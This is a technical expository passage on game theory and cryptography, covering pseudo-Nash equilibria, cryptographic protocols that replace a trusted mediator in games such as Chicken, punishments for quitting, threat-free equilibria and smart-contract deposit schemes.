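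The two notions can differ when the game changes with n. Suppose X pays $0 or $2 with equal probability, and Y pays 2²ⁿ dollars with probability 2⁻ⁿ and otherwise nothing. Y's expected payoff is 2ⁿ dollars and X's is $1, but X dominates Y because Y almost certainly pays nothing in polynomially many plays.

This comparison fits well with cryptography because averaging polynomially many results and checking which average is larger is itself an efficient test. Replacing a payoff with a computationally indistinguishable one therefore can't change which strategy dominates. The main theorem of Psomas and colleagues follows from this. If a protocol securely replaces an ideal device in a game, such as a sealed envelope, then every pseudo-Nash equilibrium of the ideal game becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium of the real one.

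To see why, suppose some deviation in the real game won the comparison. Because the protocol is secure, a simulator turns this deviation into one in the ideal game with indistinguishable payoffs. The ideal deviation would then also win the comparison, which is impossible if the players started from an equilibrium. The theorem lets an economist analyze a game with envelopes without having to analyze the cryptography. Halpern, Pass and Seeman proved a similar theorem earlier for computational Nash equilibrium, but it applies only when the real game matches the ideal one move for move.

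### A tiny chance of a vast gain

Psomas and colleagues give an example with a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders therefore do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Suppose it is worth $100 to Ann, $80 to Carol, $60 to Bob, and less to each of a hundred others. All the bidders send the auctioneer commitments to their bids. The auctioneer publishes the commitments in shuffled order without names, and opens only the second-highest one, to prove the price. Each bidder would also like to know who values the item most, since this would help in later auctions.

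If everyone bids honestly, the opened commitment is Carol's. If Bob traced it back to her, he would learn only that she didn't bid the most, which barely narrows down who did. But if Bob bids a million dollars, he wins and pays Ann's bid of $100, and the opened commitment is hers. He loses $40 on the item, but if he can undo the shuffle, he learns that Ann values it most.

This plan is pointless if the shuffle is perfectly random, but a real auctioneer uses a pseudorandom shuffle, which Bob has a negligible chance of undoing. If the information is valuable enough, Bob gains from the plan on average. Honest bidding is then no longer a Nash equilibrium, though it is still a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. The flaw in the cryptography changes the bids, and the item goes to the wrong person, whereas in the guessing game the flaw only gave Bob a reason to do extra computing.

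If Bob's extra chance of undoing the shuffle is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the information must be worth about 5 × 10³¹ dollars to make up for his $40 loss. Psomas and colleagues get payoffs this large by letting them grow exponentially with n. In one version of the guessing game, Bob's payoff doubles with each bit he gets right, so a perfect guess pays 2ⁿ and random guessing pays (3/2)ⁿ on average. Suppose an attack breaks the commitment with probability 2 to the power −√n, which is negligible. When n is 100, this probability is about one in a thousand, and the attack is worth about 10²⁷ on average, against 4 × 10¹⁷ for guessing. Choosing at random is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, but the usual security guarantee is too weak to show that it is a computational Nash equilibrium.

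It is debatable whether a rational player should ignore such chances. At n = 100, someone who had bought a million of the Y tickets every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in three million of ever winning. Psomas and colleagues say that their definition describes a player who can think through only a limited number of plays. But under standard decision theory, a player should maximize expected payoff, and the ticket's expected payoff is about 10³⁰ dollars, although a player who faces the choice only once will not see that average.

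The rule also gives no extra weight to rare disasters. Suppose a deviation earns one cent more on average than the prescribed strategy, but has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of losing 2ⁿ dollars. A player who follows the rule should deviate, because the rule compares only averages. Someone who thinks it reasonable to pass up the ticket may think this risk reckless.

For most practical purposes the dispute doesn't matter. A chance of 2⁻¹²⁸ of winning $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output, is worth about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ dollars. When the stakes are fixed, the players can choose a key long enough to make any such chance worth almost nothing, and both definitions then lead to the same conclusion. Pseudo-Nash equilibrium is mainly useful because it is simpler to work with and doesn't require checking how fast the payoffs grow. Some games still have no equilibrium under this definition. In the race to solve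 puzzles, the faster player wins a dollar nearly every time, so comparing average payoffs immediately shows the advantage of being faster.

### Assumptions about the world and about behavior

Neither definition allows for the possibility that somebody already knows how to break the commitment. Longer keys don't necessarily make this less likely. Psomas and colleagues call the premise that nobody can break it a state-of-the-world assumption, and they put trusted hardware and trusted setups in the same category. Their theorem holds for protocols that rely on such assumptions.

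The theorem doesn't extend to protocols that rely on assumptions about behavior, most often that a majority of participants follow the instructions. An equilibrium is supposed to explain why people would follow the instructions, so an analysis that assumes most of them do has assumed part of its conclusion.

Blockchains show how this can go wrong. A blockchain is a public record that many computers, called miners, maintain together, and its security proofs typically assume that honest miners control most of the computing power. Suppose a miner gets a large reward for finishing a task quickly and a small one for finishing it slowly, as measured by timestamps in the record. Working quickly is so expensive that, with a perfect record, the miner would do better to work slowly. But on some blockchains miners can manipulate the timestamps. The miner can then work slowly and still claim the large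 reward, so the prediction based on a perfect record is wrong.

The theorem also requires the protocol to be secure only against a single dishonest participant, because a Nash equilibrium means that no player can gain by deviating alone. A pseudo-Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out Ann and Bob gaining by cheating together, as two colleagues can when they pool what they have seen to work out a third one's salary.

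## Replacing a mediator with a cryptographic protocol

A mediator is a trusted party that privately recommends a move to each player before a game. Players don't have to follow the recommendations, but Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that they can earn more with a mediator than without one. Dodis and colleagues proved that two players with limited computing power can replace the mediator by talking to each other.

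### What a mediator adds

Their example is Chicken, where each player chooses to be cautious (C) or daring (D). This version pays more than the earlier table when both players are cautious. Ann picks the row, and the first number in each cell is her payoff in dollars.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has the same three Nash equilibria as before. With the new payoffs, in the two equilibria where only one player dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. In the third, each player decides by a fair coin toss and gets 2.5 on average.

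Ann and Bob do better if they toss one coin in public to decide who dares than if they toss separate coins. With the public coin, each earns 3 on average, and neither wants to deviate after seeing the result, because both outcomes are Nash equilibria. No mixture of Nash equilibria gives both players more than 3. They would earn 4 each if both were cautious, but either one would then want to switch to D.

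Suppose a mediator picks one of (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C), each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only their own move. If the mediator recommends D to Ann, she knows that Bob's move is C, so she gets 5 by playing D and would get 4 by playing C. If the mediator recommends C, Bob's move is equally likely to be C or D. Playing C gives her 4 or 1, and playing D gives her 5 or 0, so both average 2.5. She can't gain by disobeying in either case, and neither can Bob. Each gets 3⅓ on average.

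Such a distribution is a correlated equilibrium. The exact condition is that for every player i, every move aᵢ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative a′ᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where p is the probability of a combination of moves and the sums run over everything the other players might do.

The mediator has to keep the recommendations private. If Ann knew that Bob had also been told to play C, she would dare. She plays C only because Bob might dare, so the mediator cannot recommend (C, C) more often than (C, D). Otherwise, Ann would do better to dare whenever the mediator recommended C. Therefore, 3⅓ is the most any mediator can secure for both players in this game.

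In *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria*, Barakbayeva, Cai and colleagues use a traffic light as an everyday example of a mediator. A driver who crosses alone gains 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and a crash costs both drivers 100. The light prevents crashes, but a public coin would do the same job, and nothing would change if each driver could also see the other's light. Chicken needs a real mediator because the payoff above 3 depends on neither player seeing the other's recommendation.

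A mediator can also leave the players worse off. Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, replace (C, C) with (D, D) in the list of three. The result is still a correlated equilibrium, because a player who receives D expects 2.5 from either move, but each player's expected payoff is only 2, less than they would get by tossing separate coins.

### Why talk is not enough for unlimited players

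Cheap talk is communication that doesn't bind the players or directly affect their payoffs. Suppose Ann and Bob have unlimited computing power and talk before they play Chicken. They may toss private coins, but both hear every message, and encryption doesn't help because either can break it. Their moves are therefore independent given the conversation. Each must also be playing a best reply to the other, or somebody would gain by deviating. So whatever they say, they end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Their average payoffs are averages of Nash payoffs, which in Chicken means at most 3 each.

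Dodis and colleagues credit this limit to Imre Bárány. *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (2013) describes the limit as exact, because cheap talk can also reach every such average, but only if both players can speak at the same time. If they take turns, the player whose message decides who dares will decide in their own favor. Bounded players can avoid this problem with Blum's protocol for tossing a coin by telephone, but a fair coin gives them a payoff of only 3.

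The limit disappears with four or more players. Bárány proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992) that they can randomly choose a combination of moves through plain conversation, with each player learning only their own move. Two helpers who don't play are enough for a game between Ann and Bob. The helpers can tell Ann things that Bob doesn't hear, so Ann and Bob no longer share one conversation.

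Protocols of this kind draw from a finite list, so every probability has to be rational. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) proposes a method for five or more players that also covers irrational probabilities such as √2/2. Three players split the distribution into rational distributions and prepare encrypted recommendations, and two others choose among these using a random real number that only they know. Bounded players gain little from this method because they can round each probability to n binary digits and change the payoffs by a negligible amount.

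### The theorem

Dodis and colleagues extend a two-player game by adding a stage of cheap talk before it. They prove that if secure two-party protocols exist, then for every correlated equilibrium of the original game, the extended game has a computational Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs.

A protocol cannot achieve more than a mediator can, because a mediator could run both sides of Ann and Bob's conversation in private and tell each player the resulting move. In particular, cryptography cannot make (C, C) stable in Chicken, because each player would switch to D just before moving if they expected the other to play C.

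The assumption about secure protocols is not much stronger than necessary. Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, cite a result that any protocol that replaces the mediator for certain interesting classes of correlated equilibria yields oblivious transfer, which is enough to build general secure computation.

### Picking from a list that neither player can read

General methods for secure computation would prove the theorem, but Dodis and colleagues also give a simple protocol for the usual case, in which the mediator picks at random from a short list of pairs of moves. They call this task correlated element selection. For Chicken, the list is (C, D), (C, C), (D, C), with Ann's move first. A pair can be listed several times to make it more likely.

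The protocol needs an encryption scheme that lets anyone turn an encrypted message into a fresh encryption of the same message, or of a shifted one, without being able to read it. The Goldwasser–Micali scheme does this with squares modulo n, where n is the product of two primes that only Ann knows. If both primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, the negative of a square is never a square. Ann encrypts C as a random square and D as the negative of a random square. She can easily tell them apart using the primes, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it without them. Multiplying an encrypted move by a random square gives a new encryption of the same move, and multiplying it by the negative of a random square gives an encryption of the opposite move.

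1. **Permute and encrypt.** Ann shuffles the list, encrypts all six moves separately, and sends them to Bob as three pairs.
2. **Choose and blind.** Bob picks one of the pairs at random. He makes a fresh encryption of Ann's move. He tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse his own move, and makes a fresh encryption of the result. He sends both to Ann.
3. **Decrypt.** Ann decrypts her move and keeps it. She decrypts the other message and tells Bob what it contains.
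4. **Unblind.** Bob reverses the answer if he reversed the move in step 2, and so learns his move.

Here is a run with n = 77, which is far too small to be secure.

| Position after the shuffle | Ann's move | Bob's move | What Ann sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | 4 and 68 |
| 2 | C | C | 25 and 16 |
| 3 | D | C | 41 and 64 |

The 4 is 2², and the 68 is −3², since 77 − 9 = 68. Suppose Bob picks position 1. He multiplies 4 by 10² and gets 15. His coin flip comes out "reverse", so he reverses his own move by multiplying 68 by −4², which gives 67. Ann finds that 15 is a square (of 20), so her move is C. She finds that 67 is also a square (of 12), so she tells Bob "C". He reverses this and gets D.

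Ann has the primes, so whatever Bob hides from her has to stay hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power. It does, because Bob could equally well have made the 15, a random square, from the 4 or the 25, and his coin hides his own move. She learns only that her move is C, which leaves Bob's equally likely to be C or D. Bob, by contrast, implicitly knows Ann's move as soon as he receives her message, because the numbers in the last column determine the whole list. Only the difficulty of the computation keeps it from him, which is why the limit on unlimited players doesn't apply here.

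### Keeping each step honest

Either player could cheat in the protocol so far. Ann could encrypt (D, C) three times, so that Bob always receives C and she always gets 5. Bob could ignore the list, send Ann a fresh encryption of C, and then dare. Ann could also lie to Bob in step 3 about what she decrypted.

Ann prevents the first of these by proving in zero knowledge that her six numbers are a shuffled encryption of the agreed list. She can do this the way she proved that two graphs have the same shape. Both players start from a standard encryption of the list that anyone can compute. Ann makes an extra shuffled and re-encrypted copy, and Bob tosses a coin. Depending on the result, she shows him either how the standard list turns into the copy or how the copy turns into the list she sent. If her list is false, she can give at most one of these answers.

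In step 2, Bob proves that he knows which pair he used and how he re-encrypted Ann's move. Dodis and colleagues point out that this proof need not be fully zero knowledge. It only has to hide the pair's position from Ann, who could otherwise use it to look up Bob's move.

Step 3 needs no such proof. Ann reveals Bob's whole column in its shuffled order, together with the random numbers she used to encrypt it, instead of decrypting anything for him. In the example she reveals D with 3, C with 4 and C with 8, and Bob checks that these produce 68, 16 and 64. He already knew that his column contained one D and two Cs, and if his entry is a C, he still can't tell which of the two pairs with a C he chose. He also no longer has to send Ann a blinded version of his move.

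Ann must also prove once, at the start, that her n is suitable, because a bad n could let her decrypt a message in two ways. The protocol takes five messages. Dodis and colleagues estimate the work at about 1.5 re-encryptions per pair for each unit of the security parameter, or about 180 for three pairs and a parameter of 40.

### When a player stops halfway

The proofs let each player catch the other cheating. In ordinary cryptography, the honest party can then quit, but Ann and Bob still have to play Chicken. Even if Ann cheated in the conversation, she still gets to move, and she will choose whichever move gives her the highest payoff. A full strategy therefore has to specify what Bob does if the protocol stops early.

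This matters because Ann learns her move in step 3, before Bob can learn his. She is willing to finish if her move is D, since she then expects a payoff of 5, but she might prefer to quit the protocol if it is C, since she then expects only 2.5.

If Bob starts again whenever Ann hangs up, she hangs up every time she receives C until she gets D, and she earns 5 while Bob earns 1. Suppose instead that Bob responds by playing C with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3, the same frequencies with which the mediator would have recommended them. Dodis and Rabin show that this fails too. When Ann receives C, she hangs up and plays D, which earns her two thirds of 5, or 3⅓, on average, compared with 2.5 if she obeyed. Including the times when she receives D and finishes the protocol, she averages about 3.89 and Bob about 0.78.

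In Dodis and colleagues' protocol, if Ann quits early, Bob holds her to her min-max payoff, the lowest payoff he can force on her when she plays her best reply. In Chicken he does this by playing D. Ann's best reply is C, which gives her 1. That is less than the 2.5 she expects from finishing the protocol when her move is C, so she now prefers to finish even then.

This works in every two-player game with known payoffs. In a correlated equilibrium, Ann's recommended move is her best reply to what the recommendation reveals about Bob's move. If Bob instead chose his move to hurt her, he could hold her to that expected payoff or less, even if she gave her best reply. So whatever Ann has learned, she does at least as well by finishing the protocol as by stopping. This must hold for each recommendation separately, because Ann decides whether to stop after seeing hers.

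The rest of the proof compares the real conversation with an ideal one, in which a mediator gives Ann her move first and she may then stop the mediator from giving Bob his. If she stops the mediator, Bob punishes her, so she gains nothing. If she doesn't, she is playing the original game with a mediator, where she can't gain by disobeying. Anyone can quickly compute her payoff from the final moves alone. So if she gained noticeably more in the real conversation, her payoffs could be used to tell the two conversations apart efficiently, and the protocol would not be secure. Suppose she has a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of cheating without Bob noticing. Since the highest payoff in the game is 5, this chance is worth at most about 1.5 trillionths of a dollar to her.

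The punishment may hurt Bob as well, so he might not carry it out. Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out such empty threats, and Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen proved in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that for some games, every protocol that replaces the mediator must rely on them.

Dodis and Rabin give two cases in which the method fails. When several players can collude, punishing Ann may greatly benefit her partner Carol, who can then pay Ann to stop. If the players have private information that affects their payoffs, Bob may not know which move would hurt Ann the most.

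### Advice that the players cannot read

Players can sometimes all get higher payoffs if they commit to following the mediator's recommendations before seeing them, because a player who sees a recommendation first can reject it. A distribution over the players' moves is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by refusing to commit when the others commit. A player who refuses must choose a move without seeing a recommendation.

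In games with two moves each, such as Chicken, this adds nothing. Refusing and always playing D differs from obeying only when the advice is C, which is the same comparison as before. It can matter when there are three moves:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Y** | 1, 4 | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Z** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Suppose a mediator picks a letter at random and recommends it to both players. If both obey, each earns 11/3 on average. A player who chooses without the advice while the other obeys can average at most 8/3, by playing X. But if Ann reads her advice and finds a Z, she knows that Bob will play Z, so she switches to X and gets 4 instead of 2. Whatever the other player does, X pays Ann more than Z and Bob more than Y. Once both players rule out those moves, X also pays Ann more than Y and Bob more than Z. If the players can read their advice,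 the only correlated equilibrium is therefore for both to play X and earn 3 each.

The usual way to hold players to such a promise is a binding contract. *Cryptographically Blinded Games* (Hubáček and Park, 2014) uses encryption instead. The players run a secure computation that gives each of them an encrypted move, then play a new game whose moves are encryptions of the original game's moves. Ann can submit the message she received without knowing what it contains, or refuse the advice by encrypting a move of her own choice. Since she can't read the advice, she can't accept it only when it is good. The encryption must also prevent her from altering a message she can't read, so the scheme that Ann and Bob used for Chicken would be unsuitable here.

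Someone still has to decrypt the submitted moves and carry them out, so a kind of mediator remains. Hubáček and Park argue that players need to trust it much less than the original, because everyone can check what it does and it has no influence on their choices. When players are computationally bounded, the method works for every coarse correlated equilibrium of any such game and creates no new equilibria. When players have unlimited computing power, it requires at least four players and private channels between them, and Hubáček and Park cite impossibility results showing that neither requirement can be dropped.

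### Replacing punishment with a deposit

Two recent proposals move the conversation onto a blockchain, where a smart contract, a public program that can hold money, enforces the rules. Barakbayeva and colleagues keep the recommendations private, as a mediator would. Ann gets her move from a secret random number that she can't influence and can later prove she used honestly. She prepares a list of the moves that Bob might receive given hers. In Chicken, the list is C and D if her move is C. If her move is D, the list is two copies of C, so that its length doesn't reveal her move. She shuffles the list, and Bob takes one entry by oblivious transfer, so she doesn't learn which one he took.

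After the game, both players reveal their secrets. If Ann used a false list, Bob can claim money she deposited beforehand, which must be more than she could gain by cheating. In another version, she attaches a short zero-knowledge proof so Bob can check the list before he moves. Barakbayeva and colleagues estimate the fees at about $4 for a game between honest players and $14 if there is a dispute.

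Hubáček and Yeo use a contract that draws the players' moves publicly instead of keeping them secret. Ann and Bob both make deposits, the contract draws a pair of moves, and they play. The contract can't observe the game, so each player then reports whether the other obeyed, and they report simultaneously. If Ann reports that Bob disobeyed, the contract destroys his deposit. Each deposit is one dollar more than the difference between the player's highest payoff in the game and their lowest payoff from any pair the contract might draw.

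With this method the contract can recommend (C, C) every time, which no mediator can do. In the Chicken above, the deposit would be 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. A player who dares against a cautious opponent gets 5 but loses the deposit, ending up with 3 instead of the 4 from obeying. The draw may include only outcomes that the players can't both improve on. If the contract recommended (D, D), they would agree to play something else and then vouch for each other.

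Hubáček and Yeo present their method as a more efficient alternative to secure computation, which they say usually needs assumptions about how many participants are honest. The protocol of Dodis and colleagues makes no such assumption. The main difference is that Hubáček and Yeo require players to make deposits, which change the payoffs, so the communication is no longer cheap talk.

The reports can make the scheme vulnerable to extortion. Bob's report affects only Ann's deposit, so he loses nothing by lying, and he can threaten to report her falsely unless she pays him. Ann has no reason to think that he will report honestly after she pays, but Bob can make the threat credible by setting up another smart contract that costs him money if he breaks his word. Hubáček and Yeo show that Ann can threaten him back in the same way. They conclude that the scheme is safe from such extortion if every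 outcome in the draw pays both players the same, as (C, C) does, provided that the players have no money beyond their deposits and can go to court. If some outcomes pay one player more than the other, it isn't safe.

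## Punishments that a player would not carry out

In Chicken, Bob would willingly carry out the min-max punishment that deters Ann from quitting the protocol of Dodis and colleagues, because it gives him a payoff of 5, the highest in the game. In other games the punishment also hurts Bob, and his threat is not credible if he would rather not carry it out.

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) gives an extreme example, in which one player demands a dollar from another and threatens to destroy the world if he refuses. It is a Nash equilibrium for him to pay and for her to destroy the world only if he refuses. He can't gain by refusing, and she loses nothing by making the threat because he always pays.

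Game theorists exclude such cases by also checking the players' strategies at points that the players never reach. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onward. Her threat to destroy the world fails this test, because once he has refused, she does better by not carrying it out. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, extends the idea to games in which players can't see everything that has happened. At each information set, the player has beliefs about how likely each possible situation is and must play a best reply given those beliefs. To set the beliefs at points that should never be reached, theorists imagine that every player makes every possible mistake with a tiny probability.

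### Why the usual tests fail for bounded players

Gradwohl and colleagues use a game based on a one-way permutation f to show the difficulty. A one-way permutation is a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. Ann picks a random n-bit string x and sends Bob f(x). He replies with a string, and he wins a dollar from her if it is x and loses a dollar otherwise. Guessing at random is a computational Nash equilibrium strategy for him.

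Bob's strategy isn't a best reply to any particular message, though. For each message there is a short, fast program that prints the right x, just as there is one that prints the factors of RSA-2048, but no efficient program does this for every message. Every strategy Bob could use is therefore worse than some other efficient strategy at some point in the game, so subgame perfection would exclude them all.

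Requiring only that no efficient program does noticeably better on more than a negligible share of Ann's possible messages is too weak a repair. Gradwohl and colleagues show this with a game in which the string of n zeros has a special role. In one version of the game, the payoffs are as follows, with Ann's first.

| | Bob sends zeros | Bob sends another string |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann sends zeros** | 2, −1.5 | −2, −2 |
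| **Ann sends another string** | −2, −2 | 1, −1 (or −1, 1 if Bob finds x) |

Suppose Bob plans to answer every message, including zeros, with a random string other than zeros. Ann then avoids sending zeros and nearly always wins 1. Bob's plan passes the weaker test because zeros is only one of 2ⁿ messages. But if Ann did send zeros, Bob would lose 1.5 by replying with zeros and 2 by carrying out his plan. If she expects him to choose the smaller loss, she sends zeros and gets 2.

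### Threat-free Nash equilibrium

Gradwohl and colleagues start from the observation that one player's bad play often doesn't threaten the other. Bob's failure to find x is bad play after nearly every message, but Ann gains from it, so it doesn't deter her. Cryptographic protocols depend on such failures.

A player faces an empty threat at some point in the game if a different move would leave that player better off, assuming that the rest of the game contains no empty threats after either move. The definition is recursive, so one applies it by working backward from the last move, after which nobody can threaten anything. A threat-free Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player faces an empty threat at any point. In the game with zeros, Bob's plan relies on an empty threat, because Ann would get 2 rather than 1 by sending zeros if he then replied sensibly.

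For bounded players, the definition ignores gains of up to ε and uses a filter to limit which programs players may choose. Gradwohl and colleagues assume that each player picks a program before the game starts and keeps it. For each game size n and each ε, the filter admits only programs that don't break the cryptography by more than ε. For any ε that is one over a polynomial in n, it must admit every efficient program once n is large enough. For example, a program could store the answers to all the roughly two million messages of up to 20 bits. The filter excludes it from those small games and admits it to larger ones, where it can only guess.

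They use this definition to build a protocol that replaces a mediator without empty threats. The players agree on a list of Nash equilibria, repeating some to make them more likely, and use several of Blum's coin tosses at once to pick one. If a player quits or sends an invalid opening, both switch to the Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player. Quitting can't benefit that player, because every equilibrium on the list gives them at least as high a payoff as the punishment. Since the punishment is itself a Nash equilibrium, the other player has no reason to deviate from it.

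Gradwohl and colleagues argue that Ann can be expected to play her part in the punishment, even though she has just broken the protocol, because the last moves are simultaneous. Bob chooses without seeing her choice, so she can't influence him by departing from the equilibrium, and she would lose or break even if she did.

The protocol works for mixtures of Nash equilibria, provided that no other mixture of the same equilibria pays both players more. In Chicken, it can replace the public coin that decides who dares, which pays each player 3 on average. It can't replace a lottery that half the time tells the players to toss separate coins instead, because that lottery pays each only 2.75. Without this condition, Ann might depart from the protocol, expecting Bob to go along because he would gain too.

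The method therefore doesn't reach the 3⅓ that a mediator can secure in Chicken with private advice.

### A game with no credible punishment

In a talk on their 2013 proof that no cryptographic protocol can replace some mediators without empty threats, Hubáček and colleagues used this game:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | 9, 9 | −25, −25 | −25, −25 | −25, −25 |
| **X** | −25, −25 | 9, 10 | 10, 9 | −100, −100 |
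| **Y** | −25, −25 | −100, −100 | 9, 10 | 4, 9 |
| **Z** | −25, −25 | 10, 3 | −100, −100 | 3, 4 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose W and get 9 each. Both do better on average if a mediator recommends (X, X), (X, Y) and (Y, Y) with probability 104/315 each, and (Y, Z), (Z, X) and (Z, Z) with probability 1/315 each. Ann then gets about 9.30 and Bob about 9.63.

The players follow their recommendations because there is a small chance that the other player has been told to play Z. If Ann is told to play Y, Bob almost certainly has been too, and she would get 10 instead of 9 by switching to X. But there is one chance in 105 that Bob has been told to play Z, and then she would lose 100 by playing X. On average, the possible gain and loss exactly cancel, so she can't gain by switching.

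| Ann's recommendation | How often she gets it | What she expects if she obeys |
|---|---|---|
| X | 66 percent | 9.5 |
| Y | 33 percent | 8.95 |
| Z | 0.6 percent | 6.5 |

Suppose Ann learns her move first and it is Z. If she quits, the min-max punishment is for Bob to choose at random among X, Y and Z. Ann's best reply is W, and both lose 25. She would rather finish, which gives her an expected 6.5, so the protocol of Dodis and colleagues is a computational Nash equilibrium here. But if she quits and plays W, Bob gets 9 by also playing W and loses 25 by punishing her. The only punishment he would want to carry out is the Nash equilibrium, in which she gets 9, so she would quit whenever she received Y or Z, about a third of the time.

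Hubáček and colleagues call a correlated equilibrium Nash-punishable if every recommendation is worth at least as much to its recipient as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. They prove that a protocol without empty threats can achieve only the payoffs of Nash-punishable correlated equilibria. In this game, every recommendation would have to be worth at least 9. The mediator could then recommend Y to Ann only if Bob was certain to be recommended Y too, but in that case she would switch to X. Similar steps eliminate every other move except W, so without empty threats the players can't get more than 9 each.

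### Telling the other player everything

The problem remains even if a protocol gives both players their recommendations at the same moment, so that neither can quit with an advantage. The proof still applies because it doesn't require the unhappy player to quit.

1. Ann finishes the protocol and receives a recommendation that is worth less to her than her worst Nash equilibrium.
2. Before they move, she sends Bob her entire record, including her coin tosses and the messages she received.
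3. Bob now knows everything that Ann knows, so she has no secret advice left that could be linked to his. Given what they share, their moves are independent, as they are for two unlimited players who hear the same conversation.
4. If neither player is making an empty threat, they must now play a Nash equilibrium or a mixture of them. Ann therefore gets at least her worst Nash equilibrium, which is more than she expected from obeying.

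In the example, Ann tells Bob that she received Z. If he expects her to play Z, he does best to play Z himself. She would then prefer Y, he would reply with Y, she with X, he with X, and she with Z again. Only W is stable. In Chicken, telling Bob what she received doesn't reliably help her. If she reveals that she received C, they may settle on the equilibrium in which Bob dares, which gives her a payoff of 1 instead of 2.5.

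The argument depends on Bob reacting to a message that is not part of the protocol. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether a realistic definition of empty threats could exclude this move and so allow more correlated equilibria.

The theorem still allows some private advice, as in the game of Chicken. Ann's worst Nash equilibrium there gives her a payoff of 1, while each recommendation she can receive gives her an expected payoff of at least 2.5, so the correlated equilibrium with a payoff of 3⅓ is Nash-punishable. With oblivious transfer, the players can run a secure computation and punish a player who quits by playing that player's worst Nash equilibrium.

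| Kind of correlated equilibrium | Cryptography that is enough to replace the mediator | Possible without empty threats? |
|---|---|---|
| A mixture of Nash equilibria | One-way functions | Yes |
| Not a mixture, but Nash-punishable | Oblivious transfer | Yes |
| Not Nash-punishable | Oblivious transfer | No, unless a punishable one has the same payoffs |

Hubáček and colleagues prove that replacing a public coin toss in one game requires one-way functions, and that reaching the best payoffs from private advice in a version of Chicken requires oblivious transfer. They conjecture that oblivious transfer is necessary for every correlated equilibrium that isn't a mixture of Nash equilibria.

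The barrier doesn't apply to larger groups in the same way. Bárány showed that four or more players can replace a mediator by talking, and *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* proves that the result can be a sequential equilibrium. A player who receives an improper message believes that the others are still following the protocol among themselves, so no player expects to be able to stop the rest by misbehaving. Three players can't always replace a mediator this way.

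Deposits also remove the barrier by changing the payoffs. With the smart contract of Hubáček and Yeo, Ann and Bob could each deposit $2 and let the contract publicly pick (X, X) or (X, Y) with equal probability. Neither would disobey, because disobeying gains at most a dollar and loses the deposit, so each would get 9.5 on average. Hubáček and Yeo prove that such a scheme is subgame perfect. The punishment is credible because reporting a cheat costs the honest player nothing.

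### Analyzing a game with envelopes instead of cryptography

Halpern and colleagues take a different approach to bounded players in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, where they introduced the game with the sealed envelope. They define when a sequence of computational games, one for each n, represents a single finite game. In their example, the finite game uses an envelope and the computational games use a perfectly binding commitment. The main conditions are:

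- **Matching histories.** Every sequence of moves in a computational game corresponds to a sequence in the finite game with the same length, the same players moving in the same order, and the same payoffs. Every string that commits to 0, for example, corresponds to putting 0 in the envelope.
- **Matching strategies.** Every strategy in the finite game has an efficient counterpart that produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities, up to a negligible difference.
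- **No new deviations.** If one player switches to any other efficient strategy, the outcomes are computationally indistinguishable from those of some deviation in the finite game.

These conditions determine what information sets mean for bounded players. In the envelope game, Bob can't tell whether Ann put in 0 or 1, so both cases belong to one information set. In the computational game, he sees different strings in the two cases. Halpern and colleagues prove that if Ann follows the counterpart of a strategy from the finite game, these strings must be computationally indistinguishable. Otherwise, Bob could play 0 in one case and 1 in the other, which no strategy in the envelope game allows. An information set in the finite game can therefore represent either a lack of information or an inability to compute the difference between cases.

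In a computational sequential equilibrium, a player's strategy must be nearly optimal at each of these information sets. The player's payoff is an average over all the strings in the set. A program that stores the right answer for one string raises this average only negligibly, so the strategy can still be nearly optimal without it. But a refusal to open the commitment belongs to a separate information set, and the players must respond to it sensibly even if it never happens in equilibrium.

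Halpern and colleagues prove two theorems about a sequence of games that represents a finite game:

- Every Nash equilibrium of the finite game has a counterpart that is a computational Nash equilibrium.
- Every sequential equilibrium of the finite game has a counterpart that is a computational sequential equilibrium, provided that players in the finite game never forget what they knew.

A game theorist can therefore solve the game with envelopes and leave the commitments to a cryptographer. The solution may miss some equilibria, because cryptography gives players new ways to cooperate. Suppose Ann and Bob both win a dollar if their bits match. Ann could choose her bit at random and commit to it with digits that Bob already knows, so he can read it and always match. With envelopes, he can't match a random bit more than half the time.

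The conditions also exclude many protocols. They rule out perfectly hiding commitments, because one string can open as 0 or 1 and so has no single counterpart in the finite game. They also rule out protocols that use several messages to carry out one move. Psomas and colleagues consider the framework too complicated for most economists and suspect that this is why few have adopted such definitions. Their own pseudo-Nash equilibrium doesn't address empty threats.

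### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

In the game with moves W to Z, obeying the mediator is a sequential equilibrium when the mediator advises both players at the same time. A conversation between Ann and Bob does not represent this game, because the computational games must have the same players and moves as the finite game. A conversation has no mediator, and in it Ann can hang up or show Bob her record. If a conversation did represent the game, the second theorem would give Ann and Bob the mediator's payoffs in a computational sequential equilibrium.

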